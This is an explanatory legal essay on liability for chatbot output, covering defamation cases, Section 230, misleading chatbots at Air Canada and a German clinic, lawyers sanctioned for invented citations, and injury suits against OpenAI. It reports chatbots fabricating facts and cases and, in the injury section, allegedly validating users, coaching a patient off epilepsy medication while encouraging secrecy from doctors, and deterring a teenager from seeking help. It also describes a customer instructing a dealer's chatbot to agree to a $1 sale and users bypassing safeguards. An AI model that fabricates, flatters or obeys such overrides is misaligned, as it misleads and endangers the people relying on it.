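| Complaint before the lawsuit | None | Letter, email and online form |
| Fault | Carelessness at least; actual malice for a public figure | Not required |
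| Burden of proof | Walters had to prove falsity | Google had to support the seriously damaging claims |
| Harm | None, as Walters conceded | Threat to the core of the business |
| What the claimant wanted | Money | An order to stop |

The facts probably account for most of the difference. Even in Munich, Walters would have struggled to show that an average reader would believe a summary of a document ChatGPT had just said it could not open. In Georgia, the publishers would have had a respectable argument that readers would take the overview about them as fact, since it reached the public without any such warning. They would still have had to prove carelessness and a right to damages, which is where the difference in law matters. Their best evidence would have been the text of 10 February, which appeared after their lawyers had told Google exactly what was wrong.

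That evidence also fits a compromise that the Munich judges left open. They thought one might require a company to check an overview only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide, because Google had received a complaint and still had not compared the overview with its sources. They rejected the idea that a company may ignore all but the obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article from a German law firm, suggests that this part of the judgment may eventually matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement the overview was.

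Not all German courts are following Munich. Four days after the Munich decision, the Regional Court of Berlin II rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. According to Grünecker, the Berlin judges thought users understand such a summary as drawn from other people's websites, so they did not treat it as the search company's own commercial message. Grünecker finds this closer to how the technology works. Both decisions can stand, because a summary can be a false statement about someone without being advertising. They are harder to reconcile on how ordinary users understand a summary.

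Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on an Oxford law blog, describes the German courts as converging on the view that companies answer for generated text. The post lists a Frankfurt decision that accepted such liability in principle, a Hamm decision based on unfair competition law, and a Hamburg order, but leaves out Berlin. The Frankfurt decision is also weaker support than it sounds, because PPC Land, a trade site on online advertising, reports that the claimant lost because the summary was not false. The Hamm case matters most for how the law develops, because the judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

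The Hamburg order of 23 September 2025 concerned Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had posted on the social network X that Campact, a German campaign group funded by donations, received taxpayers' money. The court prohibited xAI from repeating the claim. Because Grok answers publicly on X under its own account, Campact did not have the difficulty in showing publication that a private chat would cause.

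### Section 230 and generated text

American claimants may face an obstacle that German ones don't. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a customer writes on a review site that the Anchor has rats, the owner can sue the customer but not the site, even if the site ignored her complaints. The protection doesn't cover information that the service helped create, because the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it.

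People who think Section 230 covers chatbots compare a generated answer to the short extracts under a search result, which American courts have protected. On this view, the model only rearranges what others wrote, at the user's request. The main objection is that nobody else provided the sentence about Walters. Neil Gorsuch, a Supreme Court justice, suggested at a 2023 hearing that generated text goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content and so would not be protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision, have also said it does not cover generative AI. American courts have not settled the matter, and OpenAI's brief in Walters did not rely on Section 230.

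A sensible way to apply the statute is to ask where the false part came from. If a local blog falsely reports rats at the Anchor and the chatbot quotes the blog by name, the answer is much like a search extract, and the blogger is the person to sue. But if the blog reports a routine inspection and the chatbot turns this into a closure over rats, the chatbot has added the harmful part, so the company should answer for it. The Munich court took almost the same approach when it gave most weight to claims found in no source.

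Cases between these two examples are starting to reach American courts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted two suits in June as the eighth and ninth of their kind in the United States. Both allege that AI summaries exaggerated accusations that appear in published documents, a familiar complaint against newspapers. An earlier case, Battle v. Microsoft, concerned a summary that merged documents about two people with similar names. Every source in such a case could be accurate, with the falsehood coming entirely from combining them.

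### Claimants who can point to readers

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview. The company says the overview named it as a defendant in the state attorney general's lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses, but not Wolf River. The company also says customers cancelled contracts after reading the claim. If it can prove this, then unlike Walters, it will have readers who believed the claim and a financial loss, and Google will have a harder time calling it a public figure. The two sides would still dispute fault, and might dispute whether Section 230 protects Google.

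Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled that August, before any court ruled on the legal questions, and he agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware for at least $15 million over outputs that linked him to sexual assault and other crimes. In both cases he alleges that he complained and that the falsehoods continued. If he can prove that, it is his best route to showing actual malice, because a company that has received a specific complaint can't easily claim ignorance. It would still matter who at the company read the complaint and what they could have done about it.

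### The Norwegian data protection complaint

Some people can't use defamation law because nobody else is known to have seen the falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer combined correct details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children, with an invented conviction for murdering two of his sons. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb took his case to Norway's data protection authority.

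The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which Norway also applies. The GDPR requires companies to keep the personal data they process accurate, regardless of publication, fault or damage to reputation. Noyb argues that a warning about possible mistakes does not satisfy this duty. This argument is stronger under the GDPR than in defamation, because the accuracy of data doesn't depend on whether readers believe them.

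False statements about a person are hard to correct. Newer versions of ChatGPT, which can search the web, no longer gave the murder story when asked about Holmen. Noyb objects that the false information may remain inside the model, where OpenAI can't find and delete it like a database entry. A filter on a person's name would stop the output without correcting anything, and would also block accurate answers about everyone who shares the name. Companies can't use the GDPR to correct false statements about themselves because it protects only natural persons, and the Munich court rejected the publishers' GDPR claim on that ground.

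### When the user leads the chatbot to the falsehood

Google has argued in Delaware that Starbuck misused tools meant for software developers to induce hallucinations, and that he has not identified anyone the false output misled. This is a version of the misuse defence, and its strength depends on how much the user steered the answer.

A leading question alone should not help the company much. People worried about a shop will ask whether it is a scam, and a competent developer expects this. The Munich judges treated the search words and the answer separately and held Google liable for the answer. In that case, Google's own software had suggested the leading word.

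The company has a stronger defence if the user asked for the falsehood. Someone who tells a chatbot to write a news report about the Anchor's owner going to prison knows that the report is fiction, so they won't read it as a statement of fact. The same is true of a user who gets past a refusal with a jailbreak. The company could also argue under Section 230 that the user supplied the accusation. If the user then posts the report as real news, other people may believe it, but the user is the obvious person to sue. The company's role is easier to criticise if its model writes realistic crime reports about named private people on request.

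American courts are reluctant to compensate people for a publication they invited, which is a problem for claimants who type the prompts themselves. An answer that a claimant's lawyer obtained on purpose shows what the chatbot can generate but little about who has read it. The lawyer should begin with a neutral question that a customer would ask, and keep the entire conversation.

The company may reply that the neutral question never produced the falsehood in its own tests. The lawyer should then ask how many tests it ran, because a modest number of clean results can't rule out a low failure rate.

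Riehl asked ChatGPT repeatedly for a summary, which according to AEI is how the false claim came about, but he did not lead it in this sense because he never suggested that Walters or anyone else had stolen money. Cason used the warnings Riehl received to decide how he would have understood the answer, and did not blame him for causing it. If Riehl had printed the story on AmmoLand.com, Walters could have sued him and used the warnings that protected OpenAI as evidence that he was careless.

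## Businesses and professionals who pass chatbot text to others

Riehl checked ChatGPT's story and never published it, but other people pass generated text on to readers who expect it to be right. An airline does this when its website's chatbot answers a passenger, and a lawyer does it by pasting generated paragraphs into a brief. Courts have fairly consistently held that whoever passes the text on must take care that it is accurate. A lawyer can do this by reading the brief before filing it, but a business cannot review every chatbot answer before a customer sees it.

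### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gives no bereavement rate once travel is complete. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto, bought a ticket home five days later, and then applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused. In February 2023, an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem.

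Moffatt claimed $880 (all sums in this case are Canadian dollars) from a body that decides small disputes in British Columbia. In Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to prove five things:

- The company owed the claimant a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because Air Canada was selling a service and Moffatt was a consumer buying it.
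- The statement was untrue or misleading, as the employee had admitted.
- The company was careless in making it. Air Canada answered that the correct rule was on another page, but did not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.
- The claimant reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no reason to know which part of the site was wrong.
- The reliance caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

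Air Canada also argued, without saying why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers summarized this as in effect making the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, since companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. Rivers held that the chatbot is part of the airline's website and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site. A California statute, AB 316, now rules out a similar argument.

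Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 for the difference in fares, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. (His own figures give a difference of $670.88, because two of his additions are each off by $10.) Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put people where they would have been without the false statement. But Rivers gave Moffatt the cheaper fare, which comes close to making the airline keep the chatbot's promise.

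The decision is a weak precedent. Neither side had a lawyer, and Rivers decided the case from written submissions. On a mailing list for scholars of private law, Steve Hedley called it a low-level ruling that analysed the problem only superficially. Low (2024) asked what the airline's contract terms were and whether they included an entire agreement clause, which excludes anything outside the written contract. Nobody could tell, because Air Canada referred to its terms without producing them. It also didn't explain how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the error may have come from an outdated script instead of a hallucination. A company that produced its terms, its test records and a dated log of corrections would have a better chance of showing that it had taken care.

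### The clinic in Hamm

A company in Germany can lose in court over its chatbot's false answers even if it took care. Two doctors known on social media as Dr Rick and Dr Nick run Aesthetify, a company that offers minimally invasive beauty treatments. Neither holds a specialist qualification. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on Aesthetify's website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes. In reply to two further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

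Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, complained a week later. The company immediately switched the chatbot off. It then added an instruction to answer neutrally when asked about specialists, and a filter that suppresses the German word for "specialist". But it would not sign a binding undertaking or pay the association's €260 in costs, so the association sued under the law against misleading advertising.

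On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected Aesthetify's main defence, which was that no human decision lay behind the chatbot's answers because it worked autonomously, on probabilities. The judges compared the chatbot with a program that assembles contracts from a customer's answers, whose output Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already attributed to the company offering it. Aesthetify had chosen to put the chatbot on its site and could limit what it said, as its own repair had shown. According to the law firm Härting, the ruling treats a chatbot's answers as the operator's own conduct. Because the answers were Aesthetify's own, the association did not have to prove fault.

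When a repair can be used as evidence, a company that fixes its chatbot quickly also helps show that it could have done so earlier. The company in Hamm gained little from its quick repair. American federal courts generally refuse to admit later repairs as proof of negligence, partly to avoid discouraging them.

Aesthetify also said that a contractor had built the chatbot using only the clinic's own web pages and lists of common questions, none of which contained the false titles. The judges said a careful clinic would have expected patients to ask about specialist qualifications and the chatbot to hallucinate in its answers. They set strict standards for healthcare and thought the error would have been easy to prevent before launch. The company is also responsible for its contractor. These reasons were a fallback in case a higher court decides that liability requires carelessness, so an appeal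 would have to defeat both lines of reasoning.

Aesthetify finally argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles. The judges knew of no evidence for that, and thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they expect machines to make fewer mistakes. They added that the company would probably not have installed a chatbot if it believed its customers distrusted chatbots.

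The order bans the claims and sets a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It does not compensate patients, so anyone who chose the clinic because of the titles would have to bring a separate claim. The judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a law firm's case summary, listed the ruling as not final in June. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats Moffatt and Hamm as a possible trend towards strict liability for what a company's chatbot says on its own website. Moffatt does not go quite that far, because carelessness was still part of the test. DLA Piper had found no comparable American ruling by that June.

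### Customers who trick a sales chatbot

The Hamm judges left open whether a company answers for false statements that a user provokes with slanted questions. The questions about the two doctors were neutral. A customer who deliberately manipulates a chatbot is a clearer case, and the best-known example involves a car.

In December 2023 a visitor to a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website told its sales chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said and to describe each reply as legally binding. He then offered to buy a new SUV for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. He published the exchange, which made the dealer look foolish. He did not get the car, and no court ruled on whether the deal was binding.

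The buyer would probably have lost. Courts decide whether someone has made or accepted an offer by asking what a reasonable person on the other side would have understood. No reasonable buyer would think that a dealer meant to sell a new SUV for a dollar, especially a buyer who had dictated the seller's answer. The phrase "legally binding" doesn't help him because he dictated it along with the rest of the answer.

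The law on mistakes leads to the same result. In the English case of Hartog v Colin & Shields (1939), a seller of hare skins mistakenly quoted a price per pound instead of per piece. A pound contained about three skins, so the buyer would have paid roughly a third of the intended price. Because the trade normally dealt by the piece, the judge found that the buyer must have known of the error and could not hold the seller to it. American courts also tend to release a party from a serious mistake that the other side caused or had reason to know about. A buyer can usually rely on a shop assistant's apparent authority, but not if he knows that the assistant isn't allowed to agree to the deal. Whether or not a chatbot counts as an agent in law, a customer who has to override its instructions knows that the dealer did not want it to accept the deal.

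The trick matters mainly as evidence of what the customer knew, and customers can lose in court without using one. In Singapore, a group of buyers ordered more than a thousand laser printers from a website that mistakenly listed them at S$66 each instead of S$3,854. They had not manipulated anything, but the courts refused to enforce the sales because the buyers had known the price was an error.

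Suppose a car lists at $40,000 and the dealer's lowest acceptable price is $38,000.

| What happens in the chat | Is the dealer likely to be bound? |
|---|---|
| The customer instructs the chatbot to accept $1 | No. The customer knows that the dealer has not agreed. |
| The chatbot answers an ordinary question with a price of $4,000 | Probably not. A missing zero should make any buyer suspicious. |
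| The customer bargains, invents a rival's quote of $35,000, and the chatbot matches it | Uncertain. The price is believable, but the lie may let the dealer cancel. |
| The customer asks for the best price and the chatbot offers $36,000 | Quite possibly, if the offer is definite and nothing says that staff must confirm it. |

The customer's claim in the last case is stronger if the dealer takes a deposit, sends a confirmation, or notices the error and stays silent for a week. It is weaker if the chat window states clearly, before any price appears, that only a salesperson can agree a sale. Even if no contract exists, a customer who reasonably relied on the offer might recover his losses, such as the cost of a wasted journey, though these would be much less than a $2,000 discount on the car. The dealer can prevent most of these disputes by having the software take prices from the dealer's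 stock list and send every order to a salesperson.

### Invented citations since Mata v. Avianca

Lawyers began to get into trouble with chatbot text in 2023, when lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. The brief contained ten such decisions, according to Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. On 22 June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, he found bad faith in the lawyers' "conscious avoidance" and in their false and misleading statements to him.

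In 2025 Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It held about 712 decisions that December (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 1,398 by May 2026. By 23 November it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

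New cases may be slowing. Robert counts 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly attributes the slowdown to better models and tools. In February the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

Some of the fall is probably due to delays in finding cases. The four quarterly figures (1,390 in total) and the 712 from the year before add up to 2,102, so about 230 of the 2,334 must be older cases that Charlotin added later. The recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. The totals also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI text that caused no trouble. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

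Of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill counted in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Courts usually give people who represent themselves a warning. About one in five of the entries involving lawyers (116) record a professional sanction. Among entries that give a sum of money, the median is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204.38, but these figures include both penalties and orders to pay the other side's fees.

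### What makes the punishment heavier

The number of invented cases seems to matter less than how the lawyer responds when someone notices. Coale's (2026) *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* reports that in Fletcher v. Experian, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for a reply brief with hallucinated citations and for evasive answers about them. The judges wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. In the ABA Journal, one speaker advises writing to the court immediately.

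Lawyers can be suspended for lying about their use of AI. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, suspended a lawyer for six months over a brief with hallucinations and false statements about his use of AI. The Board of Immigration Appeals then extended the suspension to immigration courts, where such a lawyer might do much of his work, in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026). In Ontario, a tribunal suspended a lawyer after finding that she had lied about using ChatGPT. She may be the first lawyer in Canada to be suspended partly over AI, according to Mach's *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license* (2026).

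Repetition is the other main reason for a severe outcome. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case, Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, in which 14 of the 60 cases the defendant's lawyer cited in one brief did not exist. When the judge asked for an explanation, his reply contained another false citation, and he then proposed a further brief with one more. In February 2026 she entered judgment against his client without a trial, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing attorney who had reported him. The client lost its case because of its lawyer's conduct, so clients have reason to ask how their lawyers use these tools.

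The newest decisions are harsher still. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases and misled a judge about where she got them. She also owes more than $647,000 in judgments for neglecting clients, incompetence and false statements, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing anyone before it. She had cited non-existent cases, made-up paragraphs of real judgments, and real cases that contradicted her, according to Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026).

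Public officials have made the same mistake. Charlotin's entries for spring 2026 include a Georgia murder case in which the state's highest court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and set aside the trial judge's order. They also include a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled because the arbitrator had relied on sources that did not exist. England's Crown Prosecution Service apologised in November for a nonexistent precedent that a senior prosecutor had cited in the High Court. A Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) traces the reference to an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may never have decided to use a chatbot, and a ban on ChatGPT alone would not have prevented the error.

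### Errors that a citation search does not find

A search of a legal database will expose an invented case, but a real case can also be misused. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real case cited for something it does not support will pass a routine database search, and even a quick skim if it concerns a related area of law. The Ohio lawyer also relied on seven real cases that either lacked the words she quoted or did not support her point, according to WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026). ChatGPT can also invent facts. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that it made up police testimony, which no search of case law would expose.

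Tools sold to lawyers reduce hallucinations but do not eliminate them. The tools look up legal documents and base their answers on them, yet UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of their responses. The tools have probably improved since they were tested, but some of the 2026 sanctions orders name specific legal products.

Victims of an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Texas sued the manufacturer 3M, among others. In September 2026, their lawyers challenged an expert witness for 3M who had used ChatGPT. According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, the lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of his report. One of his prompts asked it to show that 3M was 0% at fault.

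If an expert asks a chatbot for a report that reaches a fixed conclusion, every fact in it might be correct, but the request suggests that he did not form the independent judgement the court wants from him. Chatbots also tend to go along with what the user wants, so the chatbot's agreement adds little support to the conclusion. An honest expert could use ChatGPT to tidy his prose or to find the best arguments against his view. Keeping the prompts would let him show the court that he had done so, and lawyers on the other side will now ask for them.

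### Why the person who signs answers for the text

Under Rule 11 in American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing promises that she has made reasonable inquiries into its law and facts. A Texas state judge relied on a similar idea in 2025, when a lawyer blamed AI for quotations that the cited cases did not contain. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Hints at Sanctions Over Attorney’s AI Mistakes* (2025) reports that she told him, "I'm pinning my sanctions on your signature". A lawyer who delegates the drafting to a junior colleague or a program is still bound by the promise. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes the LiveVideo litigation in New York, in which a lawyer let others file papers under his login that he had neither written nor read. One still contained a chatbot's note introducing "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The magistrate judge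 treated the note as evidence that he had given up his duty, and did not punish the use of AI itself.

There are practical reasons for the rule. The signer knows what the document is for, chose to use the tool, can look up each source, and earns the fee. ChatGPT's developer usually knows none of this and never sees the final brief. Judges and opponents also rely on the signature so they don't have to check everything themselves. If a lawyer could blame the software, the opposing party would have to pay for that checking, despite having no say in how the brief was written.

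The rule is harsher on people without a lawyer. They sign their own filings too, but they may not know that chatbots invent cases and may lack access to a legal database. Most courts seem to take this into account by warning them first. Soon after Mata, lawyers could no longer credibly claim that they didn't know chatbots invent cases.

### The objection that checking removes the benefit

Many professionals use chatbots to save time, and some object that having to check every sentence defeats the purpose. They have a point about a short letter with a dozen citations, which may well take longer to check than to write. For longer work, the answer depends on how long writing and checking each take. The example below is a brief with 60 citations, as many as in the Flycatcher case. The times are assumptions that a firm should replace with its own.

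| Check | Number | Minutes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the decision in an official report or legal database | 60 | 1 | 1 hour |
| Open it at the cited passage and compare the quotation and the point | 60 | 5 | 5 hours |
| Read in full the decisions on which the argument depends, and see whether later courts overruled them | 8 | 30 | 4 hours |

The checks take ten hours. Suppose the lawyer would need 24 hours to research and write the brief alone, and 6 hours with a chatbot. The time saved is

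24 − 6 − 10 = 8 hours

Checking cuts the saving from 18 hours to 8, which is still a third of the original time. The saving would disappear if checks averaged more than 18 minutes per citation, as they might in an unfamiliar field. In that case she would do better to find the cases herself and use the chatbot only to draft around them. Much of the checking is reading she would have done anyway, so the chatbot never really saved her the full 18 hours.

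The checks are cheap compared with the cost of skipping them. Ten hours of checking at $400 an hour costs $4,000, while the fee order in Flycatcher would cover about 97 hours at that rate.

Checking a random sample of a brief's citations is a good way to catch careless work, but it can easily miss a single invented case. If 14 of the 60 cited cases are invented, five picked at random will include at least one of them about 75% of the time. If only one is invented, the same sample misses it 92% of the time. Even a low error rate adds up across a long document. If each of the 60 citations independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the brief has about a 70% chance of containing at least one error.

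Asking a chatbot to do the checking is also unreliable. The lawyer in Flycatcher put his brief through three rounds of AI review, but the invented cases remained. A program that looks up each citation in a real database, however, can safely do most of the checking in the first row of the table.

A workable procedure puts the most effort into the statements that matter most:

1. Mark everything in the text that a reader could rely on, such as citations, quotations, figures, dates, names and titles. Style and structure need only an ordinary read.
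2. Confirm that every source exists by finding it somewhere other than in a chatbot's answer.
3. Open each source and compare it with the claim. In New York's federal courts, lawyers have to read the authorities they rely on, so a strict judge may expect more than five minutes on each.
4. Read in full whatever the conclusion depends on, and look for later changes.
5. Note who checked what, and correct any error openly as soon as it comes to light. Deleting a fake case but keeping the argument it supported is not a correction, as an Oregon court held in 2025.

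The same steps work for an accountant's figures or a doctor's summary of research, with accounts or clinical guidelines in place of law reports.

### Checking a chatbot that answers customers

A business has to test in advance the answers that would harm customers most if they were wrong. The clinic could have tested questions about its doctors' qualifications, and Air Canada questions about refunds. As a rule of thumb, 300 correct answers in a row give about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a chatbot that failed 1% of the time would pass 300 independent tests only about 5% of the time.

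Suppose a company runs each of its ten riskiest questions 300 times, in the different wordings customers use. An employee who knows the right answers can read all 3,000 responses in a little over eight hours, at ten seconds each. For questions where an error would only annoy people, such as opening times, 60 runs without an error are enough to suggest a failure rate below 5%. The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the system prompt or the developer updates the model.

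A business doesn't have to abandon its chatbot over one failure in the 300. For a question with a fixed answer, the software can display the approved policy text word for word instead of generating a reply. That would have given Moffatt the right refund rule in November 2022, at almost no cost to the airline.

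## Users injured by wrong advice or after getting round the safeguards

When someone at home asks ChatGPT about a dizzy spell, no lawyer or clinic checks the answer before they act on it. If the answer leads to an injury, the user or their family has to sue the developer. OpenAI has responded to such claims by arguing that the user should not have relied on ChatGPT and that the user misused it. The misuse argument is most persuasive when the user bypassed a safeguard, but several recent claimants say they did not.

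### Wrong medical advice

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT told him his dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure were not yet serious. ChatGPT was then running on GPT-4o, a model that critics have called too agreeable. It allegedly advised him to stay in his recliner and avoid much movement until he had had eight to ten more episodes. About two weeks later, on 13 July 2025, blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. IBTimes UK's *'God Is Still Holding Your Body Together'* reports that doctors told him long inactivity had probably caused the clots. He also says that ChatGPT's appeals to his Christian faith led him to ignore people close to him who urged him to see a doctor.

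The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes the lawsuit as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as medical advice, because two months earlier the parents of a college student who died of an overdose had sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT told him about combining drugs. They allege that it coached him without saying that the mixture would probably kill him, as Field (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Gave Student Fatal Drug Advice, Parents Say*.

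A claimant in an American civil case has to show that the advice more probably than not caused the injury. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 70% chance that Winters would have gone to hospital if ChatGPT had told him to, and an 80% chance that treatment would then have prevented the embolism. The chance that better advice would have spared him is

0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

which is just enough. If the first figure is 60%, the product falls to 0.48 and he should lose, although each step is still more likely than not. Juries seldom do this sum, but a defence lawyer can make the same point without numbers. Winters has another way to prove causation. If inactivity caused the clots, the advice to keep still was harmful in itself, whether or not a hospital could have helped. OpenAI can answer that he was already spending most of his time in the chair.

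OpenAI's spokesman said that nobody should use ChatGPT as a substitute for a doctor. Under the company's terms, users should also not treat its output as their only source of truth. Winters had other sources, since people around him were telling him to get help, and a jury may hold that against him. His lawyers reply that he trusted the chatbot over those people because of its confident tone and religious language.

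The warning is also hard to reconcile with how people use the product. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and in January 2026 it opened a dedicated health service, so it can hardly claim that it didn't expect people to rely on ChatGPT for medical advice. If one in 100,000 of those people received an answer that led to a dangerous delay in treatment, there would be more than 3,000 such delays a week. Many others presumably see a doctor sooner because of ChatGPT, and that benefit is relevant to whether the product is reasonably designed.

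The parents of Bowen Wan filed the most detailed of these complaints on 27 October 2026. Wan, a 31-year-old engineer in Seattle, had had epilepsy since she was 14. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that she feared her medicine was affecting her speech in job interviews and asked ChatGPT about reducing it. The parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule that ended the treatment within about 25 days, and that it sometimes encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February 2026, about two days after her last dose, and the medical examiner recorded a sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her neurologist told The New York Times that he would not have considered taking her off the drug.

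Her parents base part of their claim on OpenAI's Model Spec. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, its rules forbid reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user says, while its guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. The parents conclude that OpenAI knew how to build the protection their daughter needed. The comparison suggests that a stricter rule was available, and defective design claims often depend on that. It does not show that the stricter rule would have worked, because models sometimes break firm rules too.

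OpenAI could also argue that ChatGPT needs more latitude on health questions than on requests for song lyrics, because refusing all health questions would turn away patients who only want to understand a prescription. A narrower rule would avoid most of this problem. ChatGPT could explain what a drug does but refuse to plan how to stop taking it or to advise anyone to hide such a plan from a doctor.

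The family's evidence about warning signs may matter more than the Model Spec. The New York Times found that Wan expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times. If she did so only while following the schedule, that is more than six times a day. She did not have to trick the model, so OpenAI would struggle to call this a jailbreak.

OpenAI called Wan's death heartbreaking and said that the model she used is no longer available. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app the day after she died. After the overdose suit, it said that the student had used an earlier version, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Withdrawing a model protects later users but does not settle what the company owes people already harmed. No court had ruled on Wan's case when City News Service reported it.

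### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

In their complaint, quoted in Daily Sabah's *Did ChatGPT play role in California teenager's suicide?* (2025), the parents say that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" because OpenAI had built it to validate whatever Adam expressed. They allege that it gave him information about methods, at times deterred him from seeking help, and offered to help him write a note to his family. They also allege that GPT-4o had features intended to make users psychologically dependent, and that OpenAI failed to warn parents of dangers it knew about. They want damages and a court order requiring parental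 controls and an automatic end to any conversation about self-harm.

A claim about design suits the parents better than a claim about a few bad answers, because OpenAI could respond to a complaint about particular messages by pointing to what Adam had typed just before each one. Adam did not choose the design features, such as memory of earlier chats, a human manner and a tendency to agree, which were present throughout.

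In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI claimed that the harm came at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company pointed out that its terms forbid users to ask for advice on self-harm. It said that Adam had reported suicidal thoughts from the age of 11, had told people who ignored him, and had raised his dose of a medicine that he said was making him worse. The Russian technology site Ferra.ru reports that OpenAI also argued that he broke the terms by bypassing its protective measures, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times in nine months.

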